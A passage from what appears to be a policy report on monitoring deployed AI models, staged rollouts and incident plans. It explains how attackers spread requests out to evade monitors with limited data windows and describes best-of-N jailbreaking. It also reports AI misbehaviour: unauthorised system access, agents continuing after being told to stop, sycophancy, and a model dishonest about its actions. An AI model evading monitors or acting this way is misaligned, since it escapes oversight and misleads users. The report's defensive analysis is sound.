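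Internal use has much less volume. At 20,000 tasks a day, a developer would need 15 days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 task in 100,000. More common failures appear quickly. If 1 task in 1,600 received a severity grade of 3 or higher, as in OpenAI's simulation of Astra, the same developer would very probably see one within six hours.

However, internal coding will not reveal how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager, because that kind of failure never occurs in employees' tasks. Failures can also cause damage outside the company. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The first person to notice such a failure may be an outsider who doesn't know which company's model caused it.

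### Long-running agents

An agent that works for days can take days to reveal a failure. Under the central forecast of 30 serious failures a day for the email agent, the first detection should take less than two and a half hours, but only if failures can occur soon after a task begins. If they occur mainly on the fourth day, because the agent has lost track of what the user allowed, nobody will see any until then, however many customers there are. A failure rate measured over the first two days of use covers only short tasks and the beginnings of long ones.

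The record of an agent's actions is also scattered. The developer has the commands, the customer has the files, and an email provider has the messages. An agent might change a backup setting without causing any visible damage until a disk fails months later. To connect the two events, someone needs a surviving log of the change and a way to tell that the agent made it.

A monitor that checks actions as they occur gives the earliest warning, but if it checks each action separately, it can miss failures that depend on what came before. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. Each further action may look harmless if the monitor's input doesn't include the instruction to stop.

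Once the developer learns of a failure, it can halt the agent and cancel its access to other services. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot unsend an email. So an hour's delay in noticing a failure can be worse with an agent than a week's delay with a chatbot that gives slightly outdated answers.

### Health and other regulated uses

In a hospital, the people who see the consequences of a failure don't work for the developer. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides monitoring between the developer, which watches for changes in the system's performance and stability, and the organisation using the system, which checks whether it is safe in practice. The researchers, most of them Google employees, warn that data held separately by each organisation may limit this monitoring.

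They also think it unlikely that complaints and sentinel events (unexpected events that cause death or serious harm) will be enough on their own. One of their examples is a tool that drafts discharge summaries and leaves out a drug allergy. The patient may never read the summary, so they probably won't complain. The omission could stay unnoticed until another doctor prescribes the drug months later.

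A hospital could find the same failure within minutes, without waiting for an injury, by having software compare each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record. This check needs a reliable list and catches only omissions that somebody has thought to look for. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also mention silent trials, in which a tool runs alongside normal care before anyone acts on its output. The hospital can then compare the tool's summaries with the doctors' own.

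If the hospital has recorded which summaries the tool drafted, and with which version, it can recheck those summaries after discovering a fault. Otherwise it has to recheck every summary or wait until more patients are harmed. Banks and law firms also need to record which decisions involved the model. Their rules about who may read their files often prevent the developer from doing the rechecking for them.

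### Harms that take months

High volume shortens the wait for a failure to occur. It does not shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. If L is that time, the wait for a first observed harm is roughly:

L + 3 / (r × v × s × d)

Here r is the rate of conversations that eventually lead to harm, and s and d describe how many of those harms the developer can find out about. As volume grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while L stays the same.

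At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a model giving 10 million replies a day would encourage emotional reliance over 3,000 times a day. A monitor that graded every reply would probably find the first case within two minutes, but it would only show what the model wrote. It may take months to learn whether users see less of their friends as a result. Rao and colleagues add that a harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

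Suppose 2% of people would withdraw from their friends over six months anyway, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 3%. A study comparing two groups of about 3,800 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. A large service could find that many volunteers in a day, but it would have to wait six months for the result. It would also have to make sure the groups were alike at the start, since people who are already lonely may use the chatbot more.

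The model may have changed by the time a slow harm becomes apparent. OpenAI's simulation study covered four successive models in less than eight months, so a person followed for six months could have talked to several of them. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, most of the evidence will also be gone. A developer that wants to study a slow harm has to start before release, by asking volunteers for permission to keep their data longer and recording which model each of them uses.

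When consumers get wrong medical advice from a chatbot, the injuries take time to appear and very few are reported to the developer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people a day a wrong answer about medication, 1 in 10 of them acts on it, 1 in 10 of those comes to harm, and 1 in 100 of the injured tells the developer. That averages one injury a day and one report every 100 days. The developer would have to wait 300 days, plus the time the injuries take to appear, for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Pharmacists reading a sample of the answers would find the problem much sooner, though they could not tell how many people had been harmed.

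Developers should act on the fast signal when the likely harm is serious. For emotional reliance, that means deciding before launch what rate of replies encouraging it would be too high, even without proof that such replies cause isolation. The slower study can then show whether the counted replies are the ones that cause the harm.

### Models that people download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model or train it further. The share of use that the developer can inspect is then zero, so the detection formula gives no finite time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this as the lack of a central point from which the developer could observe how people use, adapt or pass on the model.

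After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still look for failures indirectly. If it also offers a similar model through its own API, it can look for patterns of misuse there, assuming that people running their own copies attempt the same things. It can test modified versions that others post publicly, and companies can warn one another about misuse. It can also build an identifying signal into the model's outputs (a watermark) or into the model itself (a fingerprint), so that investigators can trace a harmful text or an altered model to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that both signals are harder to maintain than on a model that stays on the developer's servers, and that none of these indirect methods fully makes up for the developer's lack of visibility into how people use their copies.

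Misuse on an API is probably an incomplete guide to misuse of downloadable models, because people with the worst intentions have a good reason to choose a model nobody is watching. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Monitoring a hosted model can still reveal which kinds of misuse to expect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated in a November update that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A kind of misuse that first becomes possible on a closed model may therefore reach downloadable models within about a year, which gives their developers some time to test for it before release.

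Developers can correct very little after releasing an open-weight model. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it cannot recall the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. It can publish a safer version and a warning to help people avoid the failure, but these won't stop anyone who wants to exploit it. The monitoring budget for such a model is better spent on testing before release and checking public modified versions afterwards.

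### What a developer cannot see without stored data

Under zero data retention, the developer processes a business customer's request, sends the reply and keeps neither, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material because US law requires it to report them. A real-time classifier can still check each request, so a plain request for malware is as visible as in consumer chat.

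Failures that only show up across several requests are much harder to detect. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. This is obviously an attack when 300 variations arrive in a row, but any one of them may look like a clumsy question.

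How long the developer must keep data depends on how slowly the attacker sends requests. Suppose a monitor raises an alert only when its data contain ten related requests, and an attack takes 20. If the attacker sends them all in one afternoon, one day of data is enough. If the attacker sends one every two days, the monitor needs about 19 days of data. If the attacker sends one every four days, 30 days of data never contain more than eight, and the monitor misses the attack. Keeping data for a limited time still slows attackers down, because the attack then takes 76 days instead of an afternoon.

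Stored data also help engineers trace the cause of a failure. Suppose a developer keeps conversations for 30 days and a customer reports a new kind of failure 40 days after launch. The developer can search for similar cases since day 10 but cannot find out whether the failure began at launch. If it had stored no data, it would have to reproduce the failure from the customer's description.

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, be retained for 30 days, even for customers who previously had no retention. By default, no employee could read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might cost it business, but called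 it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Many companies in regulated industries understood the reason for the rule but could not accept it, because storing data with Anthropic meant notifying their own clients, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. In August, OpenAI announced it was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose whether to share them.

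### Monitoring under the customer's control

Anthropic announced its own compromise in September, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores prompts and replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the 30-day requirement still applies there.
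2. Automated software scans the stored data for signs of serious misuse, stolen access credentials or agents going beyond what users intended. On Amazon's and Google's own platforms, the cloud provider runs this software.
3. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains details such as the category of harm and the identification numbers of the suspicious conversations, but not the conversations themselves.
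4. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the data behind it.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it allows monitoring across requests for customers who would otherwise refuse it. The customer's staff may also be better reviewers. A bank's security team knows whether a request to break into the bank's systems came from a test it had approved, and it can ask an employee whether a burst of activity at 3 a.m. was theirs. The team is also already cleared to read confidential material. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, and in those cases the customer is a victim and has good reason to investigate.

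The arrangement is weaker if the customer or someone on its security team is misusing the model, because Anthropic would know that the software had raised an alert but would have to rely on the customer's account of it. Even an honest customer needs people to handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) tells customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The large banks that helped to design the system have security teams for this, but a smaller company may let alerts wait for days.

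Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the system covers ordinary API requests but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. It adds that the customer's own staff cannot directly read the protected safety records. A customer that keeps no readable log of its own might therefore receive the number of a suspicious conversation but struggle to find out what was in it.

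Help Net Security also criticised Anthropic for not stating how much past traffic the software examines at once, which determines how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid it. Anthropic has published no detection rate or false positive rate for it, so outsiders can't tell how it compares with monitoring on Anthropic's own servers. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no data retention, so for almost twelve weeks after the announcement it presumably had little means of detecting the slow attacks that had led it to demand stored data in June.

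The most serious problem for incident response is that the evidence is split among customers. Suppose 500 business customers each have 2,000 conversations a day, and a monitor catches every case of the example failure. Each customer would need 150 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. Together they have a million conversations and ten failures a day, so a developer that received all their alerts would need only about seven hours. Anthropic does receive the alerts, so it still has this advantage for problems its software can recognise. But its staff can't read the ten conversations to find out what they have in common, and ten different companies would probably be storing them.

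If the software doesn't recognise a failure, there would be no alerts to combine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not use the stored data to train its models or classifiers, so even confirmed cases improve the monitors only if customers choose to share them. A developer planning such a system should agree with customers in advance how soon they will confirm or dismiss an alert, how long they will keep a readable log, and which details they will send when several of them report the same problem.

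## What does a staged rollout teach, and when should each stage end?

In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to successively larger or less restricted groups and decides after each stage whether to continue. A failure that takes the developer a week to notice does much less harm if only 1% of users have the new system. Each stage also lets the developer replace forecasts it made before launch with observations.

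### Limiting users and limiting capabilities

Most rollouts use some or all of four stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Common faults in ordinary work, and monitors that don't function | Misuse, and users who are unlike the staff |
| Vetted testers | Problems in specialised work | How the general public will use the system |
| A small share of users | Changes in failure rates, false alarms and demand per user | Very rare failures and slow harms |
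| Everyone | Rare failures and organised attacks | Whether the old model would have done better, since nobody is using it any more |

A developer can divide these stages further. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment test before any internal use, then a restricted period before most staff could use the model as a coding agent.

A developer can limit how many people use a system, what the system can do, or both. If it limits only the number of users, they get the complete product, so what the developer learns from them applies to later stages. Limiting capabilities lets it admit many more people, but it learns nothing about the part it withheld. Suppose the developer of the email agent in the earlier examples gives a million subscribers a version that can read messages but not send them. The developer would find out how many people use the agent and how often it misreads an email,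 but not how often it writes to the wrong person. It could combine the two limits by giving 1% of subscribers the version that sends and everyone else the reading version.

### GPT-2

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Before releasing the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

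That evidence was weak because people downloaded GPT-2 and OpenAI could not see how they used it. By August, two computer science graduates had published their own model, about the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, so waiting longer would have protected people less and less. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can observe each stage and reverse it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

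In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, access went to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work.

About eight weeks later, Anthropic extended access to around 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). To support the decision, Anthropic cited more than 10,000 serious flaws that the first partners had found, and several weeks of work with those partners and the US government. The flaws show that the model was useful, but the announcement gives no count of misuse or near misses. The first stage did reveal a problem that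 tests of the model alone could not have shown, which was that organisations could now find flaws faster than they could verify and repair them.

Such a stage can reveal little about misuse. The sample size is the number of organisations, not requests, because one dishonest employee or stolen password can account for thousands of harmful requests. If none of 50 organisations misuses the model, then by the rule of three the true share that would do so could still be as high as 6%. With 200 organisations, the upper bound falls to 1.5%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such capabilities, and 1.5% of 100,000 would be 1,500 misusers. Later applicants may also be less trustworthy than the critical-software companies that Anthropic chose first.

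For general release, Anthropic switched to limiting capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it developed its Claude Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Organisations that pass a verification process can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A US export control directive interrupted the rollout by suspending access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A staged rollout plan should therefore include how to withdraw access quickly for reasons unrelated to the developer's own measurements.

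A developer can also loosen safeguards in stages. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. When Fable 5.2 does block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but blocks would also fall if the safeguards missed more attacks. To tell the difference, the developer has to run both versions on known attacks as well as on ordinary traffic.

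### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to give its specialised security model to governments, banks, cloud platforms and security companies, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to around 50 organisations.

Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It then planned to restrict the most advanced cyber work, first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for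 defenders.

The version with restricted cyber capabilities reached users much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme on 3 September. Business customers and people on plans costing at least $100 a month began to get it a day later, and subscribers on the $20 plan a few hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Notebookcheck reports that the $20 plan included Astra only in OpenAI's agent and coding products, not in ordinary chat.

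| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First outside users | About 50 organisations | Organisations in Daybreak Access |
| What OpenAI or Anthropic withheld | The whole model, from everyone else | The most advanced cyber capabilities, from most users |
| Monitoring | 30-day storage for safety checks on later Mythos models | Checks on all outside use with tools, which can stop a task |
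| Next stage | About 150 more organisations, after eight weeks | Paid plans, after about a day |
| Main evidence for wider access | Flaws that the first partners had found | Tests and simulations from before the launch |

A single day is enough to discover that servers are overloaded or that a safeguard is blocking ordinary work, but not to learn much about rare failures. If the first organisations had given Astra 100,000 tasks that day without one serious failure, the rate could still have been as high as 1 in 33,000. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's safety overview names a result that the first day had to produce before others got access. The important safety decision was what to withhold. The stages for paid plans seem to have been mainly a way to manage demand, since they followed an order that 9to5Mac says is usual for OpenAI's releases.

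Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI also revised Astra's pre-launch scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the tests. By then the model had long since reached ordinary subscribers. If a developer relies on test results to end a stage, it is worth having a second team rerun the most important tests during that stage.

### How many conversations a stage needs

A developer usually wants to know whether a failure has become more common than it was with the old model. Suppose it gives each model the same number of conversations, n. If p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one, the number needed in each group is approximately:

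n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if there is one. For a failure rate that doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The number grows in proportion as failures become rarer, and small increases take far more data than large ones:

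| Old failure rate | To detect a rise of half | To detect a doubling | To detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 78,000 | 23,500 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 235,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.85 million | 2.35 million | 785,000 |

If the failure rate doubles, the two groups will contain about 24 and 47 failures, whatever the old rate was. How much the developer learns depends on the number of failures, so more conversations help only by producing more failures.

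If the example service gives 1% of its traffic to each group, each has 100,000 conversations a day. Detecting a doubling in the failure rate would take about two and a half days from a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, but nearly 24 days from 1 in 100,000. A business pilot with 2,000 conversations a day in each group would need more than three years for the rarer failure. As with the time to a first detection, careful monitoring alone cannot make up for having too few conversations.

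These figures apply only if the developer counts real failures. If it compares raw alerts instead, false alerts make the change much harder to detect. The monitor in the earlier example has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so when the failure rate doubles, total alerts rise by only about 1%. Detecting that rise would take around 176 million conversations per group. If people check each alert, 2.5 million per group is enough, but they have to read about 2,500 alerts from each model. The reviewers should not know which model produced which conversation, since they may judge the new model more harshly or more kindly.

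Conversations from the same person are also less informative than conversations from different people. If m is the average number per user and ρ is the correlation between them, the sample has to be larger by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each user has ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the developer needs almost twice as many conversations as it would if they were independent. Assigning each conversation to a model at random would avoid this, but users would see their chatbot's character change from one conversation to the next, and the developer couldn't tell which model caused harms that build up over several conversations.

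### Stopping rules and repeated looks

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a stage and what will happen next. Without one, the developer has to decide what to do while looking at the data. By then the launch team wants to continue and can find a reason to discount almost any bad result.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the developer runs it once. If the developer runs it after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with twenty about 25%. A common correction for five checks is to require a p-value below about 0.016 each time instead of 0.05. Tracking many kinds of failure also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent categories and only one check,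 there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has.

Widening access too early is the opposite mistake, and it is more dangerous for users. After one day with 1% of its traffic on the new model, the example service would have, on average, one case of its 1-in-100,000 failure if the rate is unchanged and two if it has doubled. The chance of seeing no cases is 37% if the rate is unchanged and 14% if it has doubled. A developer that widens access after the first day without this failure would often be giving more users a worse model.

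A simple count can avoid much of this. The other 99% of users still have the old model, so the developer knows its failure rate quite precisely and needs to measure only the new model's. Over ten days, the new model has a million conversations, which should produce about ten failures at the old rate and 20 at double that rate. A rule that stops the rollout at 16 or more failures would wrongly stop a model with an unchanged failure rate about 5% of the time and catch a doubling about 84% of the time. This takes less than half as many conversations as the table above because the old rate is already known and the rule looks only for increases.

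Staff can check this count every day without causing more false alarms, because it can only go up. If it reaches 16 on the sixth day, it will be at least 16 on the tenth, so there is no reason to wait. Daily checks would cause more false alarms under a rule that compared each day's failure rate with a limit, because the rate can rise and fall.

The complete rule for the stage might be:

| Result | Decision |
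|---|---|
| One confirmed case of a failure that could cause mass harm | Return to the old model at once |
| 16 or more cases of the example failure | Return to the old model and investigate |
| 15 or fewer after ten full days | Move to 10% of users |
| Monitors or logs fail for more than a few hours | Extend the stage by the time lost |
| Reviewers report a serious problem that no monitor counts | Hold the stage until a named person has decided |

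Another ten days at 10% of traffic would produce about 100 cases at the old rate, enough to detect an increase of about 30% with similar reliability. The final row of the table covers problems nobody has defined, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why that row is needed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users rather than be honest or give good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it far more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

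The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who talked to the model and judged its behaviour, said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The company gave the automated and A/B test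 results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem is clear |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
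| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI responded quickly. It recognised the problem three days after the rollout began and reduced the harm by changing the standing instructions before the slower rollback was ready. But the update had gone from a small trial to full release in about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Pausing at 10% of users over the weekend would probably have produced enough complaints to reveal the problem, while affecting about a tenth as many people.

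The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, which was close to what the new training signal had rewarded, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Having people or a grading model check a small sample of replies for sycophancy could have revealed the problem. Suppose 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of the new version's were sycophantic. By the formula above, checking about 430 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

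OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its other tests and A/B trials.
- It would give more weight to what expert testers found in conversation.
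- For some releases, it would add an "alpha" stage for users who volunteered to try the model and give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The first of these is the most important, because it allows a tester's unease to stop a launch. It also depends most on the people involved, since OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object or how strongly.

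### Releases since October 2026

Two later decisions show how OpenAI has applied these lessons. In late September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the model had got worse: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

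On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of mental health questions also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score was equally uncertain, a drop this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

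OpenAI released the update anyway. It published the results, as it had promised to do with known limitations, but showed the factual error rates only in a chart. It also pointed out that the new version made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Both comparisons are correct, so a stopping rule has to name the version the new model must match. A developer that always compares with an older, weaker model could allow several small declines in a row and still report an improvement each time.

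GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it became available the same day in the API and, for users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, in ChatGPT's agent and coding products. OpenAI skipped the short stage for selected organisations that had preceded the first Astra's wider release. Skipping it may be reasonable for an update to a model that customers have used for ten weeks, especially if OpenAI could replay their conversations, but updates can also regress, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

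### Objections to staged rollouts

Early users often differ from later ones. The first organisations to use Mythos and Astra were security-minded, and people who volunteer for an alpha stage are probably more experienced than average. Suppose a failure affects only people under 18, in 1 of every 10,000 of their conversations. If they account for 10% of ordinary use but only 1% of alpha use, the failure will be ten times rarer in the alpha than after launch. The developer can measure the rate for each age group and weight it by that group's share of ordinary use, but a million alpha conversations would include only 10,000 from people under 18, with one expected failure. A random share of existing users is much better, though it still excludes people the new product will attract later. Attackers can also behave well until they have full access.

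OpenAI accepts that its tests will not catch everything and argues that real use helps it find the problems that matter most to users. That is a good reason to have an early stage, but it doesn't resolve the objection about who is included in that stage.

Short stages also miss slow harms. In its first account of the GPT-4o case, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A ten-day stage can't measure this, but a developer can leave a random 1% of users on the old model for several months after everyone else has moved, then compare the two groups. This requires keeping the old model running, but companies often prefer to retire old models, as OpenAI was planning to do with GPT-5.6 soon after the release of GPT-6.2 (Blake, 2026,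 *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Retiring the old model ends the comparison and removes the simplest form of rollback.

Commercial pressure can shorten a stage or remove it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this rivalry affected the timing. OpenAI did delay the first Astra by weeks and decide not to release GPT-6.1, even though both decisions presumably cost it sales. A stopping rule gives some protection, particularly if the person who applies it is not responsible for the launch date and the company records every exception.

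Waiting has drawbacks for other people too. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, each month that Anthropic kept defenders waiting would leave them less time to repair their software before those models arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, but justified them by the danger of making attackers more effective. These arguments support giving vetted defenders early access. They are much weaker reasons to hurry an update to a consumer chatbot, because people can keep using the previous version.

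The most basic objection is that users bear the risk of an experiment they may not know about. The people in the GPT-4o trial were testing whether a new personality was safe, and some users were by then relying on ChatGPT for very personal advice. A stage reduces the total harm, but the people who are harmed did not choose to take that risk to protect everyone else. If the example failure becomes twice as common, a ten-day stage with 1% of users produces about 10 extra failures, compared with 1,000 if everyone has the new model.

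OpenAI addresses this in its alpha stage by asking for volunteers, which makes the group less representative. A developer could start with volunteers, when it knows least and the risk to each person is highest, and choose people at random only once that stage has gone well. It could tell the randomly chosen users that they have a new version and let them switch back. If many do, the developer should count them and keep their earlier conversations in the comparison, because the people who leave may be those who had the worst experiences with the model.

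## What must an incident plan settle before the first incident?

When a stopping rule requires staff to halt a rollout, the incident plan specifies who makes the change, which version users get instead, what to save for the investigation and whom to inform. Most of these decisions don't need usage data, so a developer can make them before launch, without the time pressure of an incident.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made the proposal on which this section mainly draws. The three researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had found very little public work on what to do when a model already in use proves dangerous. They adapted methods from cybersecurity, where incident response is an established job. A deployment correction, in their terms, is a restriction that a developer places on a deployed model. They describe five kinds, and the right-hand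 column adds what each one takes from ordinary users:

| Correction | Examples | What ordinary users lose |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Nothing if the developer blocks the right accounts, everything if only approved customers keep access |
| Frequency limits | Cap the prompts a user can send per hour | Speed |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, or limit how far an agent can act alone | Some answers and features |
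| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Whole kinds of work |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers or destroy it | The service |

Developers can combine different responses to an incident. Blocking an account works against one spammer, but it doesn't help when a faulty model gives bad answers to everyone.

The framework has four stages. In preparation, the developer lists threats, sets triggers, assigns roles and agrees on fallbacks with customers. During monitoring, staff investigate alerts and escalate the serious ones. Execution starts with containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and continues with remediation, which removes its cause. In recovery, the developer decides whether to restore the service and examines why its earlier checks missed the problem.

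Remediation still matters when containment fails. If a user has already circulated a dangerous design that the model produced, disabling the account won't undo that, but a repair to the system can keep the model from producing another.

### What developers have adopted

Several of these measures now appear in published policies. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes output filters, a list of vetted customers exempt from them, and planned fixes of different sizes. If the threats or safeguards change significantly, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic can also disable computer use for a suspicious account, and OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra can pause a task.

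Anthropic's report contains much less about shutdown. Its possible responses include stronger classifiers, larger bounties and better infrastructure, but not withdrawing a model. Anthropic describes these responses as "potential courses of action rather than commitments". The public version is redacted, so the internal plan may go further.

Two state laws now require some of this preparation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a similar duty. Neither law specifies who must be able to stop a model or how quickly.

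### Severity levels and triggers

Severity levels let staff act before they understand a problem. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 define four, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The example service could also use four:

| Level | Example | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Usable instructions for a weapon | The lead on duty, at once | Block the topic or stop the model |
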